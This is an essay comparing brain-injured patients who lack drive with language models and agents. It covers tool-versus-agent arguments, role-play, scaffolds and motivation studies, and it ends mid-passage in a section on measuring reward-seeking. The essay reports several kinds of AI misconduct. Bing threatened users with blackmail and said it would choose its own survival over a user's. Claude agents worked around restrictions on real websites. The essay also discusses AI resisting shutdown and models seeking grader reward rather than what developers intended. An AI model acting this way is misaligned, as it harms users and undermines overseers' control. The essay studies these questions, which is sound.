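In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen (2016) argued that people would move from AI designed only to answer to agents. He thought agents would be more useful, because nobody has to approve each step, and more intelligent, because they can choose what to learn from and what to compute. Yudkowsky had predicted in 2005 that systems without drive would fall behind, but Branwen explained why in more detail.

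His economic argument uses Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can speed up when only part of it improves. Suppose a bank takes ten minutes over each loan, five for the software to assess it and five for an employee to approve it. Even instant software would only halve the time. If the software becomes ten times faster, the decision takes 5.5 minutes, and the employee accounts for 91 percent of it. The faster the software gets, the more the bank gains by removing the employee. In high-frequency trading, where firms compete over fractions of a second, waiting for a person would be ruinous.

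People may also stop adding anything useful. Branwen's example is "advanced chess", in which players use chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, the players mainly chose among moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, teams increasingly won because the humans on the other side made errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. A person who approves a machine's decisions but can't judge them slows the machine down without making it safer.

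Karnofsky had anticipated that people might build agents to gain power over their rivals. He replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore theories of how to make an agent friendly, so the remedy was to stop people from launching unsafe agents. His reply gives a reason to change safety policy, and it largely concedes that people would want agents. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents. Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that narrow tools would still win economically.

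The patients show the disadvantage of depending on a prompter. KD was out of work until ropinirole restored some of his drive, and the travelling salesman needed hospital staff to keep him going. An employer who had to pay one person to keep another working would gain little, though the professor's teaching suggests that a timetable can serve as the prompt in some jobs.

But the patients and Branwen's tools need people for different reasons. The salesman needed encouragement to go on, while the bank's software needs permission to act. The bank can remove that need by letting the software issue loans as applications arrive, without giving it goals of its own. Branwen's economic argument therefore supports the selection reading of "must" for systems that continue and act unsupervised. It gives much less reason to expect that people will want systems with goals nobody gave them, since a bank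 has no use for loan software that develops goals unrelated to lending.

Branwen considered his argument about intelligence the more important one. A learner that chooses its own examples can learn from far fewer. Suppose an engineer wants to find the temperature between 0 and 100 degrees at which a part fails. She will need on the order of 100 tests to locate it to within a degree if she picks temperatures at random, but only seven if she always tests the middle of the remaining range, because halving 100 seven times leaves a range of 0.8 degrees. In general, the number of tests grows in proportion to 1/*e* for random choices and log(1/*e*) for well-chosen ones, where *e* is the error she will accept.

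Many other choices can improve a system in the same way, including which part of an image to examine and how long to work on a hard case. Branwen adds a short proof that an agent should do at least as well as a tool on any problem, because an agent can always decline to act, in which case it is a tool. He recognises that this assumes the agent has learned when not to act. He also says agents can be harder to build and need more computing power to train, so a tool could still be the better choice on a limited budget.

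"Agent" has become a very broad word by this point. A program that tests the middle of the remaining range chooses its own data and subgoals and continues without help. But the engineer sets its goal, and it runs only when somebody starts it and stops when it has found the temperature. Branwen's argument shows that choosing subgoals and continuing without help are valuable. It doesn't show that a system learns better if it also starts things unasked or has aims of its own, so it supports only part of the training reading.

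The argument about learning does count against Karnofsky's fixed set of data. He would let the tool request more data and have people approve the requests. That preserves much of the benefit if the system needs seven tests, but if it needs seven million, the approvals become the slowest step, and the objection is then about cost rather than learning.

Branwen also doubts that Google Maps is only a tool. He suspects that Google constantly tests changes on its users to increase its own traffic and advertising revenue. Drivers who follow its routes also alter road conditions, which changes the data it receives. The route planner may have no aim, but the company and its software together are trying to maximise something. Whether Google Maps counts as an agent depends on where one draws the boundary of the system, as with Carlsmith's automated chief executive.

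The patients reveal little about Branwen's claim that agents learn better, because the patients acquired most of their abilities before they were injured. The few results on their learning are mixed. KD's poor play in the traffic-light game looks like a failure to explore, though he may have known the better strategy and not bothered to use it. LD, the young man who had taken a heroin overdose, could learn words that his examiner chose, but could not find most of the card-sorting rules even when the examiner chose the examples.

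AlphaGo is better evidence. Its designers first trained it to predict moves in human games, which brought it to about the level of a professional. They then had it play against itself, which let it explore positions absent from those games, and it became better than any person. This shows how well learning from one's own choices can work. But like the patients, the finished program kept the ability it had gained by acting, even though it acted only when prompted. Yudkowsky expected systems without drive to be worse at thinking even after they had learned, and AlphaGo was not.

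## 2020 to 2023: prompted language models set beside the patients

AlphaGo had skill but no drive of its own, though it had gained that skill by playing and could only play Go. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was closer to the machine Smigrodzki had predicted. It could translate, summarise, write simple programs and carry on a conversation, all of which it had learned by predicting text that people had written. It did nothing until someone prompted it. Its resemblance to a patient sitting silent in an armchair depends on what causes the inactivity.

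### From prompt to reply

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) defines a language model as a conditional probability distribution, P(*w*ₙ₊₁ | *w*₁ … *w*ₙ). Each *w* is a token, which is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Given the first *n* tokens, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token.

Software cuts the prompt into tokens, runs the network once, draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. A reply of 200 tokens takes about 200 runs. Suppose the prompt is "The rice is" and the network gives "cold" a probability of 0.5, "ready" 0.3 and all other tokens 0.2 between them. If the software draws "ready", it runs the network on "The rice is ready", and the network might give a full stop a probability of 0.6. After the full stop,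 the most likely token may be an end-of-text marker. When the software draws this marker, it stops and waits for the user.

*Automatic Minds* (2025), which compares language models with people under hypnosis, describes the way a model generates text as purely automatic, with no supervisor to evaluate the output. This fits a single run of the model, but each run can use everything the earlier runs produced, so a model can write out the steps of a calculation and then build on them.

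The network computes nothing between calls. It is a stored set of numbers, called weights, fixed during training. A conversation seems continuous because the software resends the earlier messages with each new one.

Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A player asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it. A person would pick an object and remember it, but the chatbot only produces answers that fit its earlier ones. If the player asks what the object was and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well. The chatbot had no object in mind unless the software had let it write one down in hidden notes. A chat model's answer when asked what it was thinking about while it waited is therefore no evidence, whereas the professor's answer to the same question was at least some evidence.

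### Why a chat model waits

This procedure can go on indefinitely without pausing for the user, because each token that the software adds gives the network a new text to continue. Janus, who published the essay *Simulators* under that pen name in 2022, used GPT-3 to continue texts for up to hundreds of pages. A model that has only learned to predict text, known as a base model, doesn't keep to one side of a conversation. After a question, it may write an answer or the rest of a story in which somebody asks that question. Shanahan and colleagues explain that developers can turn a base model into a chatbot by running it in a program that alternates its text with the user's, and by starting the text with a description of a helpful assistant and some sample dialogue.

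Further training makes chat models better at playing the assistant, but they can still write the user's part. Chat programs use markers to show where the user's and the assistant's turns begin. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Magpie*, gave chat models only the marker that opens the user's turn, and the models wrote a user's request.

The researchers then sent each request back to the model in the usual way and collected a reply. Using two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, they produced 4 million requests with replies. More than half of the larger model's requests were for information, and others were for stories, advice, plans or help with mathematics. A base model trained on some of these requests and replies beat Meta's chat version of the same model on a standard test, although Meta had used more than 10 million examples. In longer conversations, the smaller Llama sometimes stopped writing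 as the user, so the researchers added an instruction to keep it in that role.

The professor spoke only after someone said something to him. These models did not start on their own either, since the researchers' program ran them every time and the marker indicated what kind of text came next. But they needed only a program to run them, and could then write both a question and its answer. If the professor had been like them, he would have filled the silence in the consulting room by asking the neurologist's question himself and then answering it.

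*Simulators* also attributes the passivity of these models to the way people use them. Few people wanted to leave GPT-3 running unattended, because it tended to lose coherence over long stretches and make things up.

A model's passivity is also much easier to end than a patient's. According to Riveros and colleagues, patients in long-term studies recovered little self-started action, and some got worse. A programmer can make a model run every minute by adding a timer.

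GPT-3 and its successors fit the wording of Smigrodzki's forecast, because they worked well when asked and started nothing without a cue. But he expected a machine to be passive because nobody had given it motives. A chat model would be passive between messages whatever its network was like, because the software doesn't run the network then. Testing whether the network lacks drive requires looking at what it does while it is running.

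### Comparing the patients and the models

| | People with auto-activation deficit | Prompted language model |
|---|---|---|
| Activity between cues | Very little action; some report an empty mind | None |
| Starting | Rarely without a cue | Only when a program runs it |
| Continuing | Many stop when encouragement stops | Runs until a stop marker or a length limit |
| Range of replies | Often brief; some cannot come up with possibilities | Fluent on narrow and open prompts |
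| Source of competence | Years of motivated life before the injury | Predicting text that motivated people wrote |
| Ability to learn | Some can store new material, at least with help | Uses examples in the prompt but keeps nothing afterwards without further training |
| Signs of valuing anything | Skin responds to money, but effort does not | Ratings and choices respond to incentives in the prompt |
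| What a cue can install | A task that uses skills the patient already has | A task, or a character with aims |

Patients are still awake and listening between cues, whereas a language model does no processing between calls. The professor was already listening when the neurologist asked his first question, and a patient's brain can produce a dream about shaving without any question.

Whether a model can continue by itself depends on whether "the model" includes the software loop that runs the network. The network alone stops after every token, so it needs cues far more often than the travelling salesman did. The loop supplies these cues automatically after the user gives the first one. The text then continues, but not necessarily to any purpose. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports that base models repeat themselves endlessly if the software always picks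 the most likely token and doesn't penalise repetition.

The models differ most clearly from patients with dynamic aphasia such as ANG, who failed on open prompts. *Barely Able to Speak, Can’t Stop Echoing* describes the same weakness in two people with a degenerative brain disease, who also repeated the examiner's words before answering. One replied, "Yes, I'm not tired!" when asked about being tired.

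A language model can respond even when many responses are possible, because the software always draws one. If 1,000 openings are equally likely, each has a probability of 0.001, and the software can draw one as easily as it could draw an opening with a probability of 0.99. This random draw happens outside the network and resolves the competition between responses that seems to have kept ANG from responding.

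Edwin Ko, the linguist who lost much of his spontaneous speech after surgery, told Levy and colleagues that speaking was like digging in a field for one particular buried word. A friend noticed that he could keep using a word once someone had supplied it. He knew what he meant and needed the word for it, so a word drawn at random would not have helped him. A language model can be fluent partly because it has no particular meaning to express.

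Patients seem better than these models at learning from experience. Shanahan and colleagues give the example of a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup. Unless it can look up the result, it will still name France as the champions. It can use a user's correction for the rest of that conversation, but its weights stay the same. LD, by contrast, could recall most of a new word list after a delay if the examiner gave him cues.

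### Whether models value anything

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, asked five models to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of about 1,300 tasks. The ratings were fairly stable, with an average correlation of 0.88 when the researchers asked twice. In separate sessions, they asked the models to choose between two tasks. When a model consistently chose the same one, its rating for that task was on average 12 points higher than for the other.

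The ratings also correlated with the quality of the models' work, as judged by another language model. The correlation was 0.33 to 0.41, so the ratings accounted for roughly 11 to 17 percent of the variation in quality. Some of this correlation may reflect how difficult the tasks were, because a model that gives a low rating to counting to a billion will also do it badly.

Telling the models that they would earn $1,000 made them more likely to choose a task but did not reliably improve their work. Telling them that a task was futile made them avoid it, or put in less effort when they had no choice. But that message also said there was no point in trying hard, so a model that was only following instructions would also have put in less effort.

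The models reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter. Survey respondents expected a typical person to be keen to do this and an AI to be unmotivated. Nahum and colleagues suggest that the models may answer this way because they have learned how people write about motivation, but don't claim that the models have motivation as an internal state.

The patients are hard to interpret for a different reason, because published accounts of their emotions conflict. *Cognitive, Emotional, and Auto-Activation Dimensions of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease* says that a loss of auto-activation spares emotional processing, while *The Possible Role of Apathy on Conflict Monitoring* describes patients' emotional reactions as weak and short-lived. In the grip experiment, the patients' skin responded to money but their effort did not. A model's words and choices respond to money, but it has no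 bodily response to compare them with.

Even a close match in behaviour would be weak evidence that patients and models work alike. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* describes a search for parts of a network to switch off so that it would tell stories like a person with aphasia. Some models produced the broken grammar of Broca's aphasia, and others the fluent but irrelevant speech of Wernicke's aphasia. The search succeeded in 38 of 42 combinations of model, task and type of aphasia. But it used a classifier trained on patients' speech as a guide and kept switching parts off until the output looked right, so it was bound to favour damage that produced a resemblance. Other researchers disagree about whether damaged models make the same errors as patients.

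### Characters with aims

When somebody gets the businessman to play bridge, he plays as himself, but a language model can write as someone else if the prompt describes that person. In one example from *Simulators*, the prompt describes a desperate smuggler who has to move radioactive material across guarded borders, and the model writes a plan involving contacts, bribes and a visa.

Learning to predict text gives a model this ability. To continue a story about a smuggler well, the model has to predict what a smuggler would do next. *Simulators* extends Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to such models, arguing that a predictor can simulate agents with any aims and any level of skill up to its own. Several simulated characters can appear in one scene, and they disappear when the scene changes. The model will write a mistake that ruins a character as readily as a plan that saves him.

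Engineers who built a text predictor got a system that can plan as if it had aims, although they added no part for motivation. This weakens Smigrodzki's argument that building the thinking part would not also produce drive. It is closer to Yudkowsky's idea of a single mechanism for thinking and drive, although the network does not keep any one character's aims.

A chatbot with no lasting aims of its own can still act on aims that nobody deliberately chose. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users with blackmail, declared its love for one of them, and told another that if it had to choose between his survival and its own, it would probably choose its own. Shanahan and colleagues explain this as role-play. The training text contains many rejected lovers and many machines that turn on people, and a user can lead a chatbot into such a role without meaning to. Microsoft presumably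 did not want Bing to have these aims, and some users did not knowingly ask for them.

Shanahan and colleagues say that a chatbot acts but doesn't act for itself. They add that this would be little comfort to someone who had sent real money because a chatbot was playing a swindler. Smigrodzki's claim that a machine without drive would be safe therefore has another weakness, because a prompt can temporarily give such a machine dangerous aims.

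There might also be an agent behind all the characters. According to *Simulators*, Branwen remarked that people who use GPT for long enough come to see it as an agent that cares only about playing roles. The essay objects that an agent like that should try to make its text easier to predict, improve itself and avoid shutdown. Learning to predict text gives a model no reason to do any of this, because nobody scores the consequences of its output. The text already exists, so the prediction cannot change it. The counterfactual oracle is similar, because its trainers score only answers that nobody reads.

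This argument applies better to base models than to the chatbots most people use, because developers usually train chatbots further with reinforcement learning, which does score what the model writes. Shanahan and colleagues leave open how well their account applies after this training. They cite an experiment in which some forms of the training made models more likely to express a desire for self-preservation.

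### Whether only living things act from within

One could answer that neither the characters nor the models have real motives. Kiefer (2025) gives a physical argument for this view in *On the possibility of deep alignment*. He defines an agent as something that originates change and argues that only living things originate action in the way that desire and value require.

Kiefer argues that action in a living body grows out of the constant random variation of its smallest parts, which the body's structure channels. He compares this to a fire, which draws in its own air and spreads once a person has arranged the wood and supplied a spark. He describes motivation as a tendency to maximise entropy (a measure of how varied or uncertain a system's states are) within limits set by the system's structure.

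One measure he uses to illustrate this is empowerment, the mutual information between an agent's actions *A* and the states *S* that follow: I(S;A) = H(S) − H(S|A). H(S) is the entropy of the states, and H(S|A) is the entropy that remains once one knows the action. Suppose an agent uses four moves equally often. If each move always leads to a different place, the result is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. If every move leads to one of the four places at random, the result is 2 − 2 = 0. An agent that maximises empowerment looks for situations in which it can reliably bring about many different outcomes.

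A digital computer, by contrast, depends on keeping random variation out. Small changes in voltage must not turn a 0 into a 1, and the same program can run on different machines. Kiefer compares a program to a sign made of burning letters, where the fire lights up the message but doesn't affect its wording. He concludes that putting knowledge into a computer is fairly easy, but that desire requires hardware whose own physical fluctuations help drive the system's thoughts and actions.

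If Kiefer is right, Yudkowsky's prediction that more advanced AI would lose the condition is wrong for conventional computers. More training would make a program more capable without giving it any motivation of its own.

The patients are a problem for this argument. Their cells are alive and vary at random like anyone else's, yet the patients do almost nothing unprompted. KD became more active when he took ropinirole, though he had been just as alive before. Kiefer could say that the injury keeps small fluctuations from building up into action by the whole person. But then the brain's circuits explain the difference between a patient and a healthy person, and Kiefer would need to argue separately that a computer could not have circuits with the same function.

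Kiefer acknowledges that all physical systems fluctuate, including those that run AI. In a footnote, he accepts a colleague's suggestion that generating random numbers from physical noise would be a first step towards the kind of computing he has in mind. A language model's software already draws tokens at random. If it used electrical noise for this, physical fluctuations would help determine every sentence, but readers couldn't tell the difference. Kiefer would say that in living things the variation runs through the whole system. The difference is then partly one of degree, and he doesn't say how much variation would be enough. He also accepts that, on his account, plankton are "deeply aligned" with people, so the motivation he describes is much more basic than the initiative the patients lost.

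Even if he is right about genuine motivation, a program could still start and pursue projects that nobody asked for. For anyone worried about what it might do, that would matter more than whether it really wanted anything.

### The order in which ability and drive appeared

A more serious objection to using the patients as evidence about AI is that they gained their abilities while they were motivated and lost their drive afterwards. The professor spent years getting up at three in the morning to work, and after his strokes he still had much of what he had learned. His case shows that competence can outlast drive, but not that it can arise without drive.

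The patients acquired their abilities before they lost their drive, but AI developers begin with a system that can't do anything, so they need to know whether ability can arise without drive. Yudkowsky came close to this objection in 2005, when he suggested that the patients were relying on old habits. The patients are still evidence against the conceptual reading of "must", because if agency were part of what intelligence is, they should have lost their intelligence along with their drive, however they had acquired it. But the objection does make them poor evidence against the training reading, which concerns how capable systems come about.

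None of these patients is known to have become capable without ever having had any drive. The man with a developmental form of dynamic aphasia learned to speak despite his trouble with open-ended sentences, but he may have been as motivated as anyone else. LD learned a list of words while he had little drive, but he already knew how to read, listen and take a test. A child who had never started anything would be a better test of whether ability can develop without drive. Such a child would explore very little, so other people would have to start every lesson.

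Developers train language models in much this way. They start with a network whose weights are random, and a program feeds it text that people have selected. *Simulators* uses the sentence "The answer is a question" as an example. The network makes four predictions, first "answer" from "The", then "is" from "The answer", and so on. The program scores each prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct token. If the network gave "question" a probability of 0.2, the penalty is −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61, whereas at 0.5 it would be 0.69. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to make "question" more likely in that position. Large models repeat this process over trillions of tokens.

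A model trained in this way can perform a wide range of tasks, even though it never had to decide to study, choose what to read or try anything out in the world. Language models therefore show that a learner can become competent without first having a drive to learn, which the patients could not show.

Training does have an aim, which is to reduce the penalty, but the developers chose that aim, and their program changes the network to achieve it. The network need not represent the penalty or try to reduce it, just as the models that De Sabbata and colleagues trained did not need to use the formula that had shaped their habits.

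A better reply is that motivated people wrote the training text. They chose which problems to work on, did the experiments, discarded what failed, and wrote because they wanted to explain, persuade or earn a living. Shanahan and colleagues point out that people learn language by acting in a world they share with other speakers, whereas a model learns from a record of what such people wrote. Like the professor after his strokes, the model relies on earlier effort, but that effort was other people's. So a learner can become competent without drive of its own, but these models do not show that it could do so if nobody had ever had any drive.

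This dependence may not matter to a developer who wants a useful but passive system, because the text already exists. It would matter if a passive learner could never get far beyond what motivated people had already worked out. *Simulators* argues that a predictor is not limited to the ability of the people or programs it learns from. Its example is the Decision Transformer, a network that learned from records of random behaviour and could then produce much better behaviour on request. But if a question requires an experiment that nobody has done, there is no record to learn from, and someone has to choose the experiment and carry it out. Yudkowsky's predicted disadvantage for systems without drive is most plausible in such cases.

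## 2023 to 2026: models that keep working after one instruction

GPT-3 did nothing between messages because the software around it stopped after each reply. In 2023, programmers released AutoGPT and BabyAGI, which call a language model repeatedly so that it can work through a task. By late 2026, the best agents could complete about two in five freelance projects to a professional standard. People still supplied the aim but no longer had to prompt every step. The agents therefore resembled the patients less in continuing and choosing subgoals, two of the four parts of acting on one's own.

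### The loop and the timer

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to fix the broken contact form on the shop's website.

1. The scaffold sends the request to the model, along with a list of tools, such as reading a file or running a program.
2. The model replies with an action. It might ask to read the website's error log.
3. The scaffold reads the log and adds its contents to the text.
4. The scaffold calls the model again on the longer text. The model might now find that the form sends messages to an address that no longer exists, and write a command to correct it.
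5. The loop repeats until the model writes a final answer instead of an action, or until the scaffold reaches a limit on time or money.

If the repair takes 60 calls, the shop owner gives the first cue and the scaffold gives the other 59. The network is as inactive between calls as GPT-3 was. After each action, the scaffold runs the model again with the result, without adding any advice, so the model has to work out the next step. This is like telling the travelling salesman to "go on" 60 times, which might have kept him busy. LD, the young man with the heroin overdose, also needed other people to plan anything complex for him, even after he had regained much of his drive, and a scaffold doesn't provide that help.

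A timer can also replace the shop owner's first message. A program might send the model the same instruction every 30 minutes, such as to check the inbox and deal with anything urgent. The model would then receive 48 cues a day, with no person involved after the first day. Someone chose the schedule and the purpose, so the system has no more initiative than a cook who gets up when the alarm rings. But to a customer who receives an email from it at three in the morning, it seems to act unprompted.

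The model in this arrangement still fits Smigrodzki's forecast of a machine that starts almost nothing without a cue. But the forecast is less reassuring here, because anyone who wants an AI to act only on request also has to make sure nobody has connected it to a timer.

### A patient with a pager

Rehabilitation specialists gave people similar devices long before programmers gave them to language models. *External cueing systems in the rehabilitation of executive impairments of action* (Evans, Emslie and Wilson, 1998) describes RP, a 50-year-old woman who had had a stroke seven years earlier. Her memory and general intellect were intact, but she had trouble with attention, planning, and carrying out her intentions. Like some of Laplane's patients, she also had routines that resembled obsessive-compulsive rituals. She tried a paper checklist and NeuroPage, a pager that delivers reminders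 at set times.

The researchers used an ABAB design, in which they observe a person without an aid, then with it, then without it and with it again. The alternation matters when there is only one patient because if RP had simply been recovering or getting more practice, she should have kept improving in the phases without the aid. Evans and colleagues found that both aids prompted her to act at the right time.

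RP had intentions but failed to act on them, so she did not have typical auto-activation deficit. A pager could remind her of something she already meant to do. The professor reported no such intentions, so his pager messages would have had to include what to do as well as when to do it. The salesman would probably have needed prompts all day.

| Cue | What it supplies | What it leaves to the person or model |
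|---|---|---|
| Pager message | The moment to start | Carrying the action through |
| Paper checklist | The steps, in a fixed order | Coping with anything that is not on the list |
| "Go on" from another person | A push to continue | Choosing the next step |
| Timer with a standing instruction | The moment to start, and the aim | Choosing the steps |
| A scaffold's next call | A push to continue, with the result of the last action | Choosing the next step |

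A checklist helps only if the person who wrote it foresaw the problem. An agent can write its own list and change it when a step fails. GPT-3 could also write a list of steps, but it tended to lose coherence over long stretches, so running it in a loop would have achieved little. Later models benefited from the loop because they were better at deciding what to do next.

### Performance on whole projects

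The best evidence that agents now keep working and choose subgoals comes from tasks that take many steps. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real paid freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent on the same test at high effort. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 percent.

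An agent that completes a freelance project has to decide what the client needs, produce it, notice what is wrong with it and fix it. None of the patients in the case reports is known to have done anything comparable.

But the index measures skill as well as persistence. An agent that never loses track of the task can still fail because it draws badly, so the rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent doesn't show how much better agents have become at working alone. The best agent still fell short of the professional on 59 percent of the projects.

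Google DeepMind's figures suggest that people still do a good deal of the directing. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Steering might mean telling a model which feature to build, which supplies an end, or rescuing it after a wrong turn, which supplies a subgoal, and the figure does not separate the two. Only the need for rescue is evidence that a model cannot yet work alone, since any client has to say what to build.

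Smigrodzki expected the first useful general AI to be "athymhormic, at least mildly so". An agent that finishes a project from one brief fits that forecast in having no evident project of its own, but "mildly" has to be read broadly, because the agent is more like a competent employee who never proposes anything than like the salesman.

Yudkowsky expected that AI would fall behind if its ability could be separated from its drive. Systems that keep working without a person have overtaken plain chat for long jobs, largely for the economic reasons Branwen gave. But developers can use the same network in a chat window or in a scaffold. Without the scaffold it loses its persistence, though it can still answer single questions well. Ability and persistence are therefore still separable in some of the most capable systems of 2026.

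### Whether long tasks require wanting

In 2023, Nate Soares gave a reason to doubt that this separation would last. Language models were then poor at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, and showed little sign of wanting anything. He thought these were more or less the same fact, and that AI would come to want things as it got better at long tasks.

He used "want" in a behavioural sense, without implying feelings. In this sense, a system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. In an example he took from Yudkowsky, nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

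He argued that the world keeps disrupting long plans, so a system that drifted towards a new target after each disruption would rarely reach its original one. Suppose, for illustration, that each step of a task has a 1 percent chance of going wrong, and a single uncorrected error ruins the whole task. The chance of finishing *n* steps is 0.99ⁿ. If the system notices and repairs nine errors out of ten, the chance rises to 0.999ⁿ.

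| Steps in the task | Chance of success without repairs | Chance of success with nine errors in ten repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |

The ability to recover hardly matters on a task of ten steps, but nearly all the successes on a task of 500 steps depend on it. This supports the narrower version of the conceptual reading of "must", which is about reaching distant results in an unpredictable world.

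Soares's second claim, for which he said he had even less argument, was that an AI need not pursue the target its developers trained it on. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people came to want good food, warmth and the admiration of friends, and they invented birth control. Similarly, an AI trained to overcome obstacles might pursue something its developers had not intended and treat their attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

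Several critics replied that the agency could come from a scaffold, a program that prompts a model at every step for the action that would best achieve X. The model would respond just as readily if the program specified Y, so people control what the system pursues by changing the prompt. One critic said that arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to do this, and accused Soares of switching between two meanings of "want". Another pointed to chess programs, which plan well but do nothing to stop an opponent who overturns the board.

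Soares had argued in an earlier discussion that nobody can get the benefit of a reasoner by asking it for a complete plan in advance. If a chess opponent has 30 possible replies on each turn, a plan for every sequence of ten replies has to cover 30¹⁰, or about 590 trillion, cases. Somebody therefore has to run the reasoner again after each surprise, and its aims matter every time. The critics agreed that it has to be run again, but saw no reason why asking it many times would give it an aim that it lacked when asked once.

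The agents of 2026 keep returning to a target after setbacks, as Soares said a system must to do long tasks. But the target is usually whatever the user typed, as the critics predicted. People still disagree about whether a model also has targets that stay the same when the prompt changes.

### A forecast for December 2025

Another critic gave a 70 percent chance that by 1 December 2025 AI could write novels that won at least half of their blinded comparisons with novels picked at random from an American bookstore. He was 85 percent confident that, if so, an AI about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. Together, these estimates imply about a 60 percent chance that both would happen.

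Nobody seems to have run this comparison on whole novels by the deadline, so the first part of the forecast is unresolved. The second part was never tested, because the forecaster said he did not know how to define "tool-like" to Soares's satisfaction. A novel would also have been a poor test of Soares's argument. Another participant noted that a writer can decide the plot first and then add the foreshadowing, so the work involves few of the surprises that are supposed to make wanting necessary.

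The same critic also predicted more broadly that AI could do long tasks without general goals that carried over between situations. About a month before his deadline, the best agent was completing only 2.5 percent of the freelance projects, so Soares could fairly have replied that the prediction had barely been tested. The 41.3 percent figure from November 2026 is better evidence that AI can do long tasks, but it doesn't show whether AI does them without such goals.

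### Working around restrictions

In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

The patients behave in nearly the opposite way. The young Corsican woman stayed where she was when the shade of her umbrella moved, though she only had to get up. An agent that is blocked may look for another way to do its task, including one its users would have forbidden if they had thought of it.

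The reports fit Soares's definition of wanting, since the models kept working towards a result despite an obstacle. They also confirm that a machine without projects of its own is not necessarily safe, because it can take an aim from a person and pursue it in a way the person would not accept.

It is less clear whether the ability to overcome obstacles always causes this problem. An employer wants someone who will find another printer when the first one jams, but who won't force a locked door to get to it. Most people can do both. Models may have trouble because their training rewarded finishing tasks more consistently than respecting limits. If so, developers could help by rewarding a model for stopping. If Soares is right, the problem will get harder as agents improve, because they use the same skill to get around a jammed printer and a locked door.

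### Agents with no task

A task gives a model a goal, so one way to look for goals of the model's own is to give it no task. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, did this three times with each of six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google. Ordinary scaffolds stop when the model finishes its task, but Szeider's ran for ten cycles, feeding the agent's notes and plans from each cycle into the next. The agents' only tools let them store notes in a memory and send messages to an operator, who replied briefly.

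All 18 agents found something to do. Seven set themselves projects, four ran experiments on their own behaviour, and seven wrote philosophy about their own nature. One agent, which ran on OpenAI's o3, began with the scent trails that ants lay to guide one another. It invented an algorithm with repellent trails as well as attractive ones, worked out mathematically when the algorithm would settle down, and wrote a program to test it. It couldn't run the program, so it spent the last cycle checking the code and found four mistakes. Another agent, running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, predicted that it would start its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it started by rereading its notes.

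With free time and nothing to do, the professor sat in silence, whereas these agents came up with plenty of possibilities.

But Szeider gave them a strong cue to do so. The text at the start of every cycle described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and included the instruction "you must proactively choose what to explore". To do nothing, an agent would have had to disobey repeatedly, because the scaffold called it again after every response. A fairer test would leave out the request for activity, give the agent a way to end the run, and count how often the agent ended it.

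The choice of activity depended partly on the model. All six runs with o3 and GPT-5 produced projects, and all three with Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. Szeider interprets this as a sign that each model has stable tendencies. The settings may have contributed, since he kept token sampling randomness low or at zero for most of the models, which makes repeated runs more alike. But they can't be the whole explanation, because xAI's Grok 4 ran with zero randomness and still did all three kinds of activity.

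Even a stable tendency is not necessarily an aim. A pianist may play the same tune whenever somebody says "play anything" without having waited all day for the chance. Returning to a project when given a different task, or giving something up to continue it, would be better evidence that an agent has an aim.

None of the agents asked for more capabilities or tried to continue past the end of its session. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis implies that agents with lasting goals would have reasons to do both. This is only weak evidence that the agents lacked such goals, because ten cycles is a short time and they had only a memory and an operator they could talk to.

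The agents' statements about their inner lives are even less informative. Szeider had each model continue from the records of all 18 runs and rate its own experience on a scale from 1 (none) to 10 (as rich as a person's). Grok 4 gave itself an average of 1.0 when it continued from its own runs and 9.3 when it continued from those of Claude Sonnet 4. Its rating evidently depended mostly on the text it was continuing.

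### Reward as an end that nobody intended

If "must" is read as a claim about training, developers may give a model ends of its own without meaning to. Even a critic who thought Soares had exaggerated the link between wanting and long tasks argued that a system which earns high reward in many different settings is likely to end up wanting reward, or something that regularly accompanies it.

In reinforcement learning, developers give a model tasks, a grader (which may be a program or another model) scores its attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers hope the model learns to do what they intended, but it may instead learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Both lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended.

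Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from several stages of one training run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, in which the grader rewards a certain style of code and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. The other copy got documents with these preferences swapped. Then they gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated a grader gap:

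gap = rate of *f* (grader prefers *f*, developers prefer the opposite) − rate of *f* (grader prefers the opposite, developers prefer *f*)

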